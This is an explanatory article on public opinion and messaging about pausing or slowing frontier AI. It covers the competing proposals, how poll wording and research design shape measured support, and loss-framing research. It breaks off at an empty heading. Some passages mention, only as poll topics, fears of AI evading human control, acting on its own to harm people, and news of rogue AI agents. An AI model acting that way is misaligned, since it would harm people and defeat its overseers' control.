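# Persuasion and messaging about slowing or pausing frontier AI development

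## What do calls to slow or pause AI ask for, and how is persuasion measured?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce their successors. Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and politicians have called for slowing or stopping that training, and others have opposed them. By August 2023, when Vox surveyed the debate, Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, had said Americans should cheer on his company rather than authoritarian governments, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had argued that a slowdown would let China race ahead. By September 2026, Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

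Persuasion researchers study whether arguments like these change minds, whose minds, and for how long. Their results on this topic are easy to misread because people use "slow down AI" for demands ranging from safety tests to prison sentences, and because researchers use polls, focus groups and experiments to answer quite different questions.

### The demands, from standards to a ban

Developers build a frontier model in stages. During pretraining, large numbers of specialised chips run for weeks or months while software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, test it, and release it. A government or a company can pause this process before a large training run, during it, or before release. Some newer proposals instead target automated AI research (also called recursive self-improvement),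 in which AI systems do the research and engineering for the next generation. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that gains could compound much faster than they do today if AI systems come to do this work with minimal human involvement.

The mildest demand is for mandatory standards, which are binding safety and security requirements that allow development to continue. Pollsters often call them guardrails. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for them for some time. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a law, three of which are standards in this sense: risk assessments, testing with audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. A developer that met all three could still train models as fast as it liked.

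A slightly stronger request is to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement released on 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical means and institutions with which governments and companies could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, that competition stops any one company or country from slowing alone, and that the tools for slowing together do not exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who endorsed the statement, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this was deliberate, so that people who favoured preparing could sign whatever they thought about acting yet. He also argued that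 the word "pacing" let them avoid the older terms "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown".

A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for this in September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each company would give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, the November sequel proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models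 to train future ones, and letting the government temporarily halt the development of systems for safety reasons. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he wants the government to have the power to halt development temporarily but opposes a general halt. A survey question that asks only about a "pause" would not distinguish these positions.

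Some proposals call for a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. In the best-known example, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), the signatories called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, though many people read the letter that way.

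The same nonprofit's statement of October 2025 calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no fixed end date. It would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the web version carries a later date than the launch), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would therefore not cover existing systems or much future work. Signatories disagree about how strict the statement is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the announcement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing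 in Asia Times, calls it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings fit the text, because how strict a conditional prohibition is depends on how soon one expects the conditions to be met. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a conditional halt, but for a wider range of AI development. Its *We want to hear from you* describes the goal as an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development until safety and governance are in place.

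The most restrictive proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and, separately, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators would face up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The sponsors also define superintelligence more broadly than the 2025 signatories did. Their definition includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, while the 2025 signatories had in mind systems that outperform everyone at most tasks. People who say they want to "ban superintelligence"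 may therefore disagree about which systems to ban.

News reports blur these distinctions further. The July 2026 statement "doesn't call for a stop or a pause", as The Decoder correctly reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But 6abc carried CNN's story on the statement under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). After Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining of one new model by at least six weeks, Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. People surveyed about "the AI companies' proposal" after such coverage are therefore responding to whichever version they encountered.

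### Four things a message can change

A message may change what people believe about a risk, such as how likely developers are to lose control of a system. It may also change their support for a policy, such as a six-month pause, or the issue's salience, meaning how important they think it is compared with inflation or health care. Finally, it may change what they do, such as whether they sign a petition, donate or phone a legislator, and how they vote.

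Researchers measure these with different questions, and a change in one does not guarantee a change in another. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and conclude that America should build it first, or favour a pause when an interviewer raises it but not think about it otherwise. Action is the hardest to measure, because most surveys record only what people say they intend to do, and saying so takes little effort. Even real action is an imperfect sign of agreement. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, even though he thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful.

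### What each research design can show

In an ordinary poll, everyone in a sample answers the same question, and the pollster weights the answers to resemble the population. This measures opinion at one moment, under one wording. For example, Vox reported in August 2023 on a poll that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asking 1,001 Americans whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points. The poll didn't measure persuasion, because respondents weren't shown different messages.

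A larger sample doesn't correct for a loaded question either. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", a sample large enough to bring the sampling margin below one point. But the question began with the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for such a pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". We can't tell from the poll how much this endorsement and warning added to support for a pause.

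A split-wording poll can measure how an endorsement affects people's answers. The pollster randomly gives half the sample the question with the endorsement and the other half the question without it, so any gap beyond sampling error comes from the wording. But a gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. If one half hears "pause" and the other hears "slow down", the two halves may simply be judging different policies.

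In a randomised message experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to read or watch a message and others to a control group that sees nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers identical questions. The difference between the groups is the treatment effect, usually given in percentage points. This is the design to look for when someone claims that a message persuades. Its weaknesses are that participants pay more attention than they would at home, nobody argues back, and researchers often measure the outcome within minutes. Researchers can fix the last two by adding an opposing message and surveying the same people again weeks later.

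Conjoint experiments test the policy more than the message. Respondents compare two packages whose features the researcher varies at random (a pause of six months or with no end date, a fine or a prison term, China inside the agreement or outside it), pick one, and repeat this several times. The researcher then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a package, averaged over the other features. A conjoint study of the Sanders and Casar bill could test whether the prison term reduces support for it. To learn whether most people want the bill, the researcher would also have to ask respondents to rate each package, because they have to pick one even when they dislike both.

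Campaign consultants often use best-worst choice, known as MaxDiff, to compare messages. Respondents see a handful of messages at a time and mark the most and least convincing. A statistical model then turns their choices into a score for each message. This is a cheap and quick way to sort twenty slogans, but the scores are relative, so one slogan will rank first even if none would change any voter's mind. Respondents are also reporting what they find convincing, which is often what they already believed.

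In a dial-test focus group, perhaps two or three dozen people watch a speech or an advertisement and turn a dial up or down to show how much they like what they hear. Organisers see which phrases raised or lowered the ratings and can ask why afterwards. This helps them write messages and catch words that people misunderstand. But the group is too small and hand-picked to represent the public, and people can like a sentence without changing their views.

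A before-and-after survey without a control group is the design most likely to overstate a campaign's effect. People answer a question, watch a video, and answer again; support goes up and the organisers credit the video. But some participants will have guessed what the organisers hoped for, and others change their answers because they have thought about the question for the first time. The problem gets worse when weeks pass between the two surveys, because outside events can also change opinion. If a campaign had run from September to December 2026, its measured effect would have included any effect of Amodei's two essays and of the recent disruptions to banking and air travel that Sanders cited on the Senate floor.

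### How precise a message test can be

Even a well-run experiment can be too small for the claim that people build on it. Take one with 300 people in the message group, 300 in the control group, and an outcome on which about half of them say yes. The 95% margin on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(0.25/300 + 0.25/300) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. (The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split.) If the message group comes out 5 points higher, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 13.

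If half of each group are Republicans and half Democrats, each party has only 150 people per arm, and the margin of error within a party grows to about 11 points. To test whether the message moved one party more than the other, the researcher subtracts one party's effect from the other's. The difference includes the errors of both estimates, so its margin is about 16 points.

| Claim | Margin with 300 people per arm | Total sample for a 4-point margin |
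|---|---|---|
| The message moves people overall | ±8 points | about 2,400 |
| The message moves Republicans | ±11 points | about 4,800 |
| The message moves Republicans more than Democrats | ±16 points | about 9,600 |

The sample sizes assume simple random sampling and equal numbers from each party. Weighting usually makes the true margins wider.

"It works with conservatives" can mean that a message raises support among conservatives or that it raises support more among conservatives than among liberals, and writers of press releases tend to conflate the two. Suppose a message raises support by 12 points among Republicans (with an interval from 1 to 23) and by 6 among Democrats (from −5 to 17). Only the Republican interval excludes zero, but that doesn't show that the message works better with conservatives. The difference between the parties is 6 points, give or take 16, so the message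 could even work better among Democrats. The study is equally poor evidence that the message "works across party lines", because a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Testing many messages makes it likely that some will appear to work by chance. Ten messages tested in three political groups give thirty comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, one or two comparisons would be expected to pass the usual 95% test. The messages that pass also look more effective than they are. If the margin of error is 11 points and the true effect is 4, an estimate must be at least 11 points, nearly three times the true effect, to reach significance.

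In a randomised experiment, researchers can ask for each participant's opinion before the message as well as after it, which is cheaper than interviewing 9,600 people. This lets them remove much of the initial variation in opinion. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the 16-point margin falls to about 10.

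## How many people support a slowdown, and how far does the wording decide it?

Most Americans say they want AI development to slow down, and few want to end it altogether. Support for a temporary halt lies in between, but it varies so much with how the question is asked that campaigners on opposite sides can quote accurate figures from the same survey.

### Opinion in the autumn of 2026

YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few thought AI development should stop completely, and the most common answer was to slow it down. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. But most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI and thought the United States needed it to compete.

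Adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, had four options for what US companies should do. Stopping development of powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety drew 30%, and slowing down drew 47%. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. About three-quarters of Americans therefore wanted companies to slow down or stop, and slowing was more popular than stopping by roughly three to two.

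Quinnipiac's 30% and the "very few" in the CBS poll don't necessarily conflict, because they refer to different policies. CBS reported on stopping AI completely, while Quinnipiac's option covered only powerful systems and ended once their safety could be evaluated. Someone who uses a chatbot at work but fears the next generation of models could oppose a complete stop and still choose Quinnipiac's option.

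Support for a pause was higher when the pollster left out the middle option. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and that further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Support for the pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany (Dima, 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*). Some of the people who told Quinnipiac to "slow down" would presumably have chosen a pause if the only alternative had been to continue. The two pollsters used different samples and wordings, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing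 option.

Support was higher still for the Sanders and Casar bill. In a September survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent prohibition of superintelligence. Voters who wanted only one of these had to accept or reject both, so the poll doesn't show how many people support either part. It also didn't ask voters to choose between the bill and a milder law.

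Some polls ask whether AI is developing "too fast", but people can think it is without wanting the government to do anything about it. In the AP-NORC poll reported in October by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. In May, 71% had said so in a YouGov survey for The Economist, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. The lower October figure isn't evidence that people became less worried, because different organisations ran the surveys.

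On 30 October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This poll also measured disapproval of a project, and some of those voters may still oppose a law against it.

People accept a slowdown most readily when it is a side effect of another measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% opposed this. When Quinnipiac asked about pace directly, fewer people (77%) chose a slowdown or a stop. A politician who wants slower development could therefore win more support by proposing safety standards and acknowledging the delay than by proposing a slowdown directly, although the standards might slow development very little.

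### One survey, three levels of support for a halt

The best evidence on how much the alternatives matter is a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the results, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of each question. The institute favours a cautious path for AI, but its results count against the claim that most voters want a ban.

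The institute described three policies and asked voters to compare them two at a time. With no regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and developers would face no additional rules. With mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved such systems safe.

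Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. In a separate part of the survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them.

| Question about a halt | For the halt | Against it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control: agree or disagree? | 82% | 8% | 10% |
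| Temporary ban or no regulation? | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards? | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The halt in the first row is narrower than the ban in the other two, because it covers only systems smarter than humans rather than anything more powerful than today's systems. It also leaves open whether companies should restrain themselves or be restrained by law. The second and third rows describe practically the same ban and differ by two or three words in the last sentence, yet support for it fell by 42 points when the alternative changed.

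Voters could have given these answers without being confused or changing their minds. Someone who likes standards best, a temporary ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation, but standards over the ban. A forced choice measures how many people rank one policy above another, so a ban has one level of support against no regulation and another against standards, and neither is the "true" level.

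Support for no regulation shifts for the same reason. When the alternative was a ban, 17% chose no regulation, but only 8% did when the alternative was standards. About half of the people who preferred no regulation to a ban apparently did so because they found the ban too strict.

The relevant figure depends on the choice a legislature faces. If a bill for standards is also available, the 66% to 21% result is the better guide. If standards have failed and only a ban is left, the 63% to 17% result is closer. It would be wrong for campaigners to cite the 63% as evidence that voters prefer a ban to all other policies, or for opponents to cite the 21% as evidence that four in five voters would reject a ban under any circumstances. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated alternative than as a call for prohibition, which is consistent with support for a ban falling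 to 21% when standards are also an option.

Polls that ask about each policy separately let people support several at once. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition of superintelligence, nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of respondents must have supported both policies, because the shares add up to well over 100%. Such questions show which policies people find acceptable, which is useful when only one is up for a vote, but they don't show which policy people would choose over the others.

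### The data-centre questions

The institute's questions on data centres, the buildings that house the chips for training and running AI, are a cleaner test because the wording of the ban is the same each time. The ban would prohibit building new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow data centres but impose standards on the AI systems in them, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the alternative.

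| Alternative to a local ban on data centres | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them, with no AI-specific regulation | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Allow them, with standards for the AI systems | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Depending on how the question is worded, either most voters want to ban local data centres or more voters would accept them than ban them. In a third question, which didn't offer a ban as an option, voters preferred data centres with standards to data centres without them by 73% to 6%. Support for unregulated data centres also changed with the alternative offered, falling from 21% to 6%.

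The 19-point drop is a rough measure of how many people support the ban only conditionally. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 19 in every 100 chose the ban over unregulated data centres but not over the alternative that included standards. The number is higher if some people switched in the opposite direction. About 38 in every 100 prefer the ban to both alternatives.

Opposition to local data centres was much firmer than opposition to more powerful AI systems. About two-thirds of the support for the data-centre ban remained when voters were offered standards instead (38 out of 57), compared with one-third for the ban on more powerful systems (21 out of 63). This may be because the standards didn't address what people dislike about data centres. Those listed in the question included safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers, but the question didn't mention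 water or electricity, which TechRadar lists among the reasons for local opposition. Standards for AI models address the same dangers as a ban on more powerful models, so voters could more easily accept them as a substitute.

### What the options promise

The standards in the institute's survey were an attractive option because they would address extreme risks, including by preventing AI "from evading human control". Someone who supports a ban because nobody yet knows how to guarantee control might object that the question assumes the standards could do so. If the pollster had added that experts disagree about whether such standards would work, fewer people might have chosen them over the ban.

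The no-regulation option had the opposite problem, because it came without the arguments about innovation, cost and competition that an opponent of regulation would make. Voters read only that developers would face no additional rules and that users would bear the responsibility. The AI Policy Institute writes that it included the counterargument to regulation in these central questions, but the published wording of the three questions doesn't contain one.

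Other questions in the survey did include an objection. In one, voters read that critics thought government safety tests on AI models might give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American development; 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. In another, about a bill requiring safety tests before release, voters read that opponents expected slower innovation and too much government control; 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it. So a majority still supports some kind of oversight after reading a one-sentence objection, but 78% to 8% probably overstates its size. The survey didn't test support for a ban after voters had read the arguments against it.

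A pollster can also write the reasons into the options. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox's headline described the careful approach as going slow, but a voter who was happy with the current pace and wanted more testing would also have chosen it. Fox's pollsters drew voters at random from a national voter file, so the public's general caution is unlikely to come only from the kinds of people who join online panels.

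The AI Policy Institute's respondents came from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The stated margin of error of 4.2 points holds only if the weighted sample behaves like a random one. If people who join panels feel differently about technology from other voters, the margin doesn't cover the resulting error. The institute reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, which is reassuring about the method but doesn't validate the 2026 answers.

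Errors of this kind affect the level of support more than the differences between questions. If panel members are 5 points keener on bans than the public, both the 63% and the 21% are too high, but the gap between them is about right. The institute says it showed different wordings to different respondents on some topics. But the published results show no reduced sample sizes for the questions on bans and data centres, so everyone seems to have answered all of them. If so, differences between groups can't explain the gaps, though earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

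### People who agree with both sides

The highest support for a halt in the institute's survey is the 82% who want companies to demonstrate control first. That figure comes from asking people whether they agree with a statement, the question format that most easily inflates support. Some people agree whatever the statement says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may want to be polite or finish quickly, or they may find a reasonable-sounding statement hard to reject when they have never thought about the issue.

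The standard check for the effect of wording is to reverse the statement. The Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey did this for regulation that slows AI development. It found that 71% supported such regulation when the statement was in favour of it, and 37% opposed it when the statement was reversed. Nobody can sincerely both support and oppose the same regulation, so the two shares should total at most 100%, but they total 108%.

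A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every respondent is a real supporter, a real opponent, or someone who agrees with any statement, and call their shares s, o and a. Then

s + a = 71, o + a = 37, and s + o + a = 100,

which gives a = 8, s = 63 and o = 29. On these assumptions, real support is 63% rather than 71%. If some people disagreed with both statements or had no opinion, the share who agree with anything must be larger and both real shares smaller. With 10% in that group, for example, real support would be 53% and real opposition 19%.

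Support leads opposition by 34 points in both cases, because the people who agree with everything add equally to the 71 and the 37. Using only the favourable statement, and counting everyone who didn't agree with it as an opponent, would have given a lead of 42 points. Asking in both directions therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the lead than of support. Some of the 8% may have misread the reversed statement, which would produce a similar pattern.

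The AI Policy Institute didn't publish a reversed version of its statement about control. If agreement bias were as large as in the simplest version of this model, the 82% would fall to 74%, and if it were twice as large, to about two-thirds. So a majority probably does support requiring control first, but by a smaller margin than 82% to 8%.

Another of the institute's statements had a second defect, which was that it required a single answer to both a claim about risk and a demand on Congress. It asked voters whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of increasingly powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 84% agreed. Anyone who thought the risk was small but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no accurate answer to give.

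### How the early polls differed

Polls found majorities for slowing AI before the events of 2026. In the August 2023 poll by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. That is close to the 77% who chose slowing or stopping in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, but the two polls offered options too different for the results to be treated as a trend.

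The 2023 polls on a pause were less consistent. YouGov tried three wordings that year and found 58%, 61% and 60% support, so small changes in phrasing made little difference. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% in favour and 25% against. An early survey of people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, found more opposition than support. Prolific's users may have been less receptive to a pause because they are comfortable enough with technology to do paid research online. But the surveys differed in both wording and participants, so we can't separate their effects.

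Change is easier to measure when one pollster repeats a question. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite, little changed from its March poll despite much news about rogue AI agents in between. Expecting everyday harm isn't the same as supporting a slowdown, but the result is a reason not to assume that each alarming event produces a jump in opinion.

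### Safety against innovation in seven countries

A conjoint experiment avoids several of these problems through random variation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiment tested what people want regulation to achieve, not whether they want a pause.

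Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening technological innovation in AI), authorship (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

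Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation. This difference was about four times the effect of having governments rather than firms write the rules, or of regulating internationally rather than nationally. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China the estimate was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

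A 12-point effect sounds small beside Fox's 80% to 20%, partly because conjoint results use a different scale. It means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share who chose safety when the two proposals really did differ in purpose, then

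0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × p ≈ 0.56,

so p ≈ 0.6. When respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, then, about six in ten proposals that they picked were the safer ones. That is still far from 80%, perhaps because Lundgren and Tallberg described the benefits and risks evenly and let the other features of the proposals differ too. Inattention may also have weakened the result. Only 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who did.

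Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also found that respondents chose the first proposal in 55.8% of pairs, although the content was random. This preference didn't bias the results, because they had balanced the features across both positions, but it could bias an ordinary poll with a fixed order. It probably doesn't explain the AI Policy Institute's results. The institute's printed questionnaire lists the bans second in the questions where they won and first in the questions where they lost. If voters saw them in that order, a preference for the first option would have made the drop in support smaller.

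People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than others did. The experiment randomised the proposals but not the respondents' views of AI, and people who already worry about AI may differ from others in many ways. The result therefore does not show that a message that makes AI seem riskier will increase support for safety.

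## Does it help to describe what would be lost?

Describing what people stand to lose can change which option they pick, but it doesn't reliably make an appeal more persuasive. Psychologists have shown many times that people choose differently when they see the same outcomes described as losses. There is much weaker evidence that a loss frame, which describes what people will lose rather than gain or keep, persuades more people. Campaign advice tends to merge these two claims into one slogan, that losses loom larger than gains.

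Both claims concern equivalence framing, which means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. Most public arguments about AI differ through emphasis framing, which means stressing one consideration rather than another. One side talks about cures and the other about lost jobs. A study comparing those two arguments can't show whether losses persuade better than gains, because the arguments contain different facts.

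### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths, so 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

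| Wording | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 22% | 78% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have switched programmes when the wording changed (72 − 22 = 50). With about 150 people in each group, the margin of error on that 50-point gap is roughly 10 points, so chance can't explain it. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

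They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is whatever they treat as neutral. The word "saved" invites them to start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while "die" invites them to start from nobody dead and count downwards. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later described the value of an outcome x as

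v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient, 2.25, makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Both figures are medians from 25 graduate students who chose between sums of money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

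In the version about lives saved, the sure programme is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106 and the gamble is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so people should prefer to save 200 for certain. In the version about deaths, without the coefficient for now, the sure programme is a loss of 400^0.88 ≈ 195 and the gamble is a loss of two-thirds of 600^0.88, or about 186, so people should prefer the gamble.

Putting the coefficient back multiplies both perceived losses by 2.25, to 439 and 418. The gamble's perceived loss is still about 5% smaller, as it would be if the coefficient were 1 or 10. The preference therefore reverses because the value curve bends, not because of loss aversion, although popular accounts often use the disease problem to illustrate loss aversion.

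People also tend to treat moderate and high probabilities as lower than they are, and Tversky and Kahneman thought this contributed to the result. Under the weighting formula in their 1992 paper, a chance of one in three counts as about 0.34 and a chance of two in three as about 0.56. The gamble is then worth about 94 in the first version, almost the same as before, but counts as a loss of only about 157 in the second. So weighting makes the gamble much more attractive when the outcomes are deaths. But weighting alone can't produce the whole reversal. Without curvature, saving 200 people would be worth 200 and the gamble about 202, so people would have no reason to prefer the sure programme in the version about lives saved.

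### How well the effect has held up

Later researchers have reproduced the effect many times, usually at a smaller size. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues also repeated the money gambles behind prospect theory, changing little from the original study except the currency amounts, according to Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*. Their results support the theory in general, but the study didn't test the disease problem.

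Psychologists mainly disagree about what causes the effect in the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will live. "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. If people read the sentences that way, the sure programme sounds better in the first version than in the second, and choosing differently is reasonable. Other psychologists think people reduce the numbers to a simple contrast, in which saving some people sounds better than perhaps saving none, and some deaths sound worse than perhaps no deaths.

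On either explanation, the effect should disappear when both sentences give the full outcome, and in most earlier studies it did. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 combinations of complete and partial descriptions. Some combinations enlarged, removed or reversed the effect, but a framing effect also appeared when the descriptions were complete. Only 97 people saw the complete descriptions, so this finding needed a larger test.

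DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran that test with 1,697 US adults in spring 2024. The sample matched the census well on most characteristics but included too many graduates. Each person made four choices between a sure option and a gamble with the same average outcome, in scenarios about an infectious disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied which option came first, because the earlier experiment had always listed the sure one first. The 477 people who saw complete descriptions this time still showed the framing effect, according to DeKay's preprint. What the sentences leave out therefore explains only part of the effect.

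Results are less consistent when people judge a policy they know from the news. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 how their state should loosen its COVID restrictions. The sure option was only about 5 points more popular when Gaines described lives saved than when he described deaths, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the sample was split among three versions, the margin of error was about 8 points. The result is therefore consistent with a modest effect, but not with one near the original 50 points.

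Most other replications from 2020 found a clear effect, although none as large as the original, which is evidence against the idea that wording matters less once a decision feels real. In Gaines's own data, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID, the opposite of what that idea predicts, though the group was too small for a firm conclusion. Gaines also repeated the figure of 600 in the version about lives saved, which made it easier to see that the options were equivalent.

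Prospect theory describes people's average behavior better than their individual choices. In the original experiment, about a quarter of each group chose against the theory's prediction, and the theory doesn't explain why. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a comparison of four models in which a mixture of them best fitted most people's choices. A campaign that relied on the theory would be wrong about many of the people it reached.

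### Messages about losses

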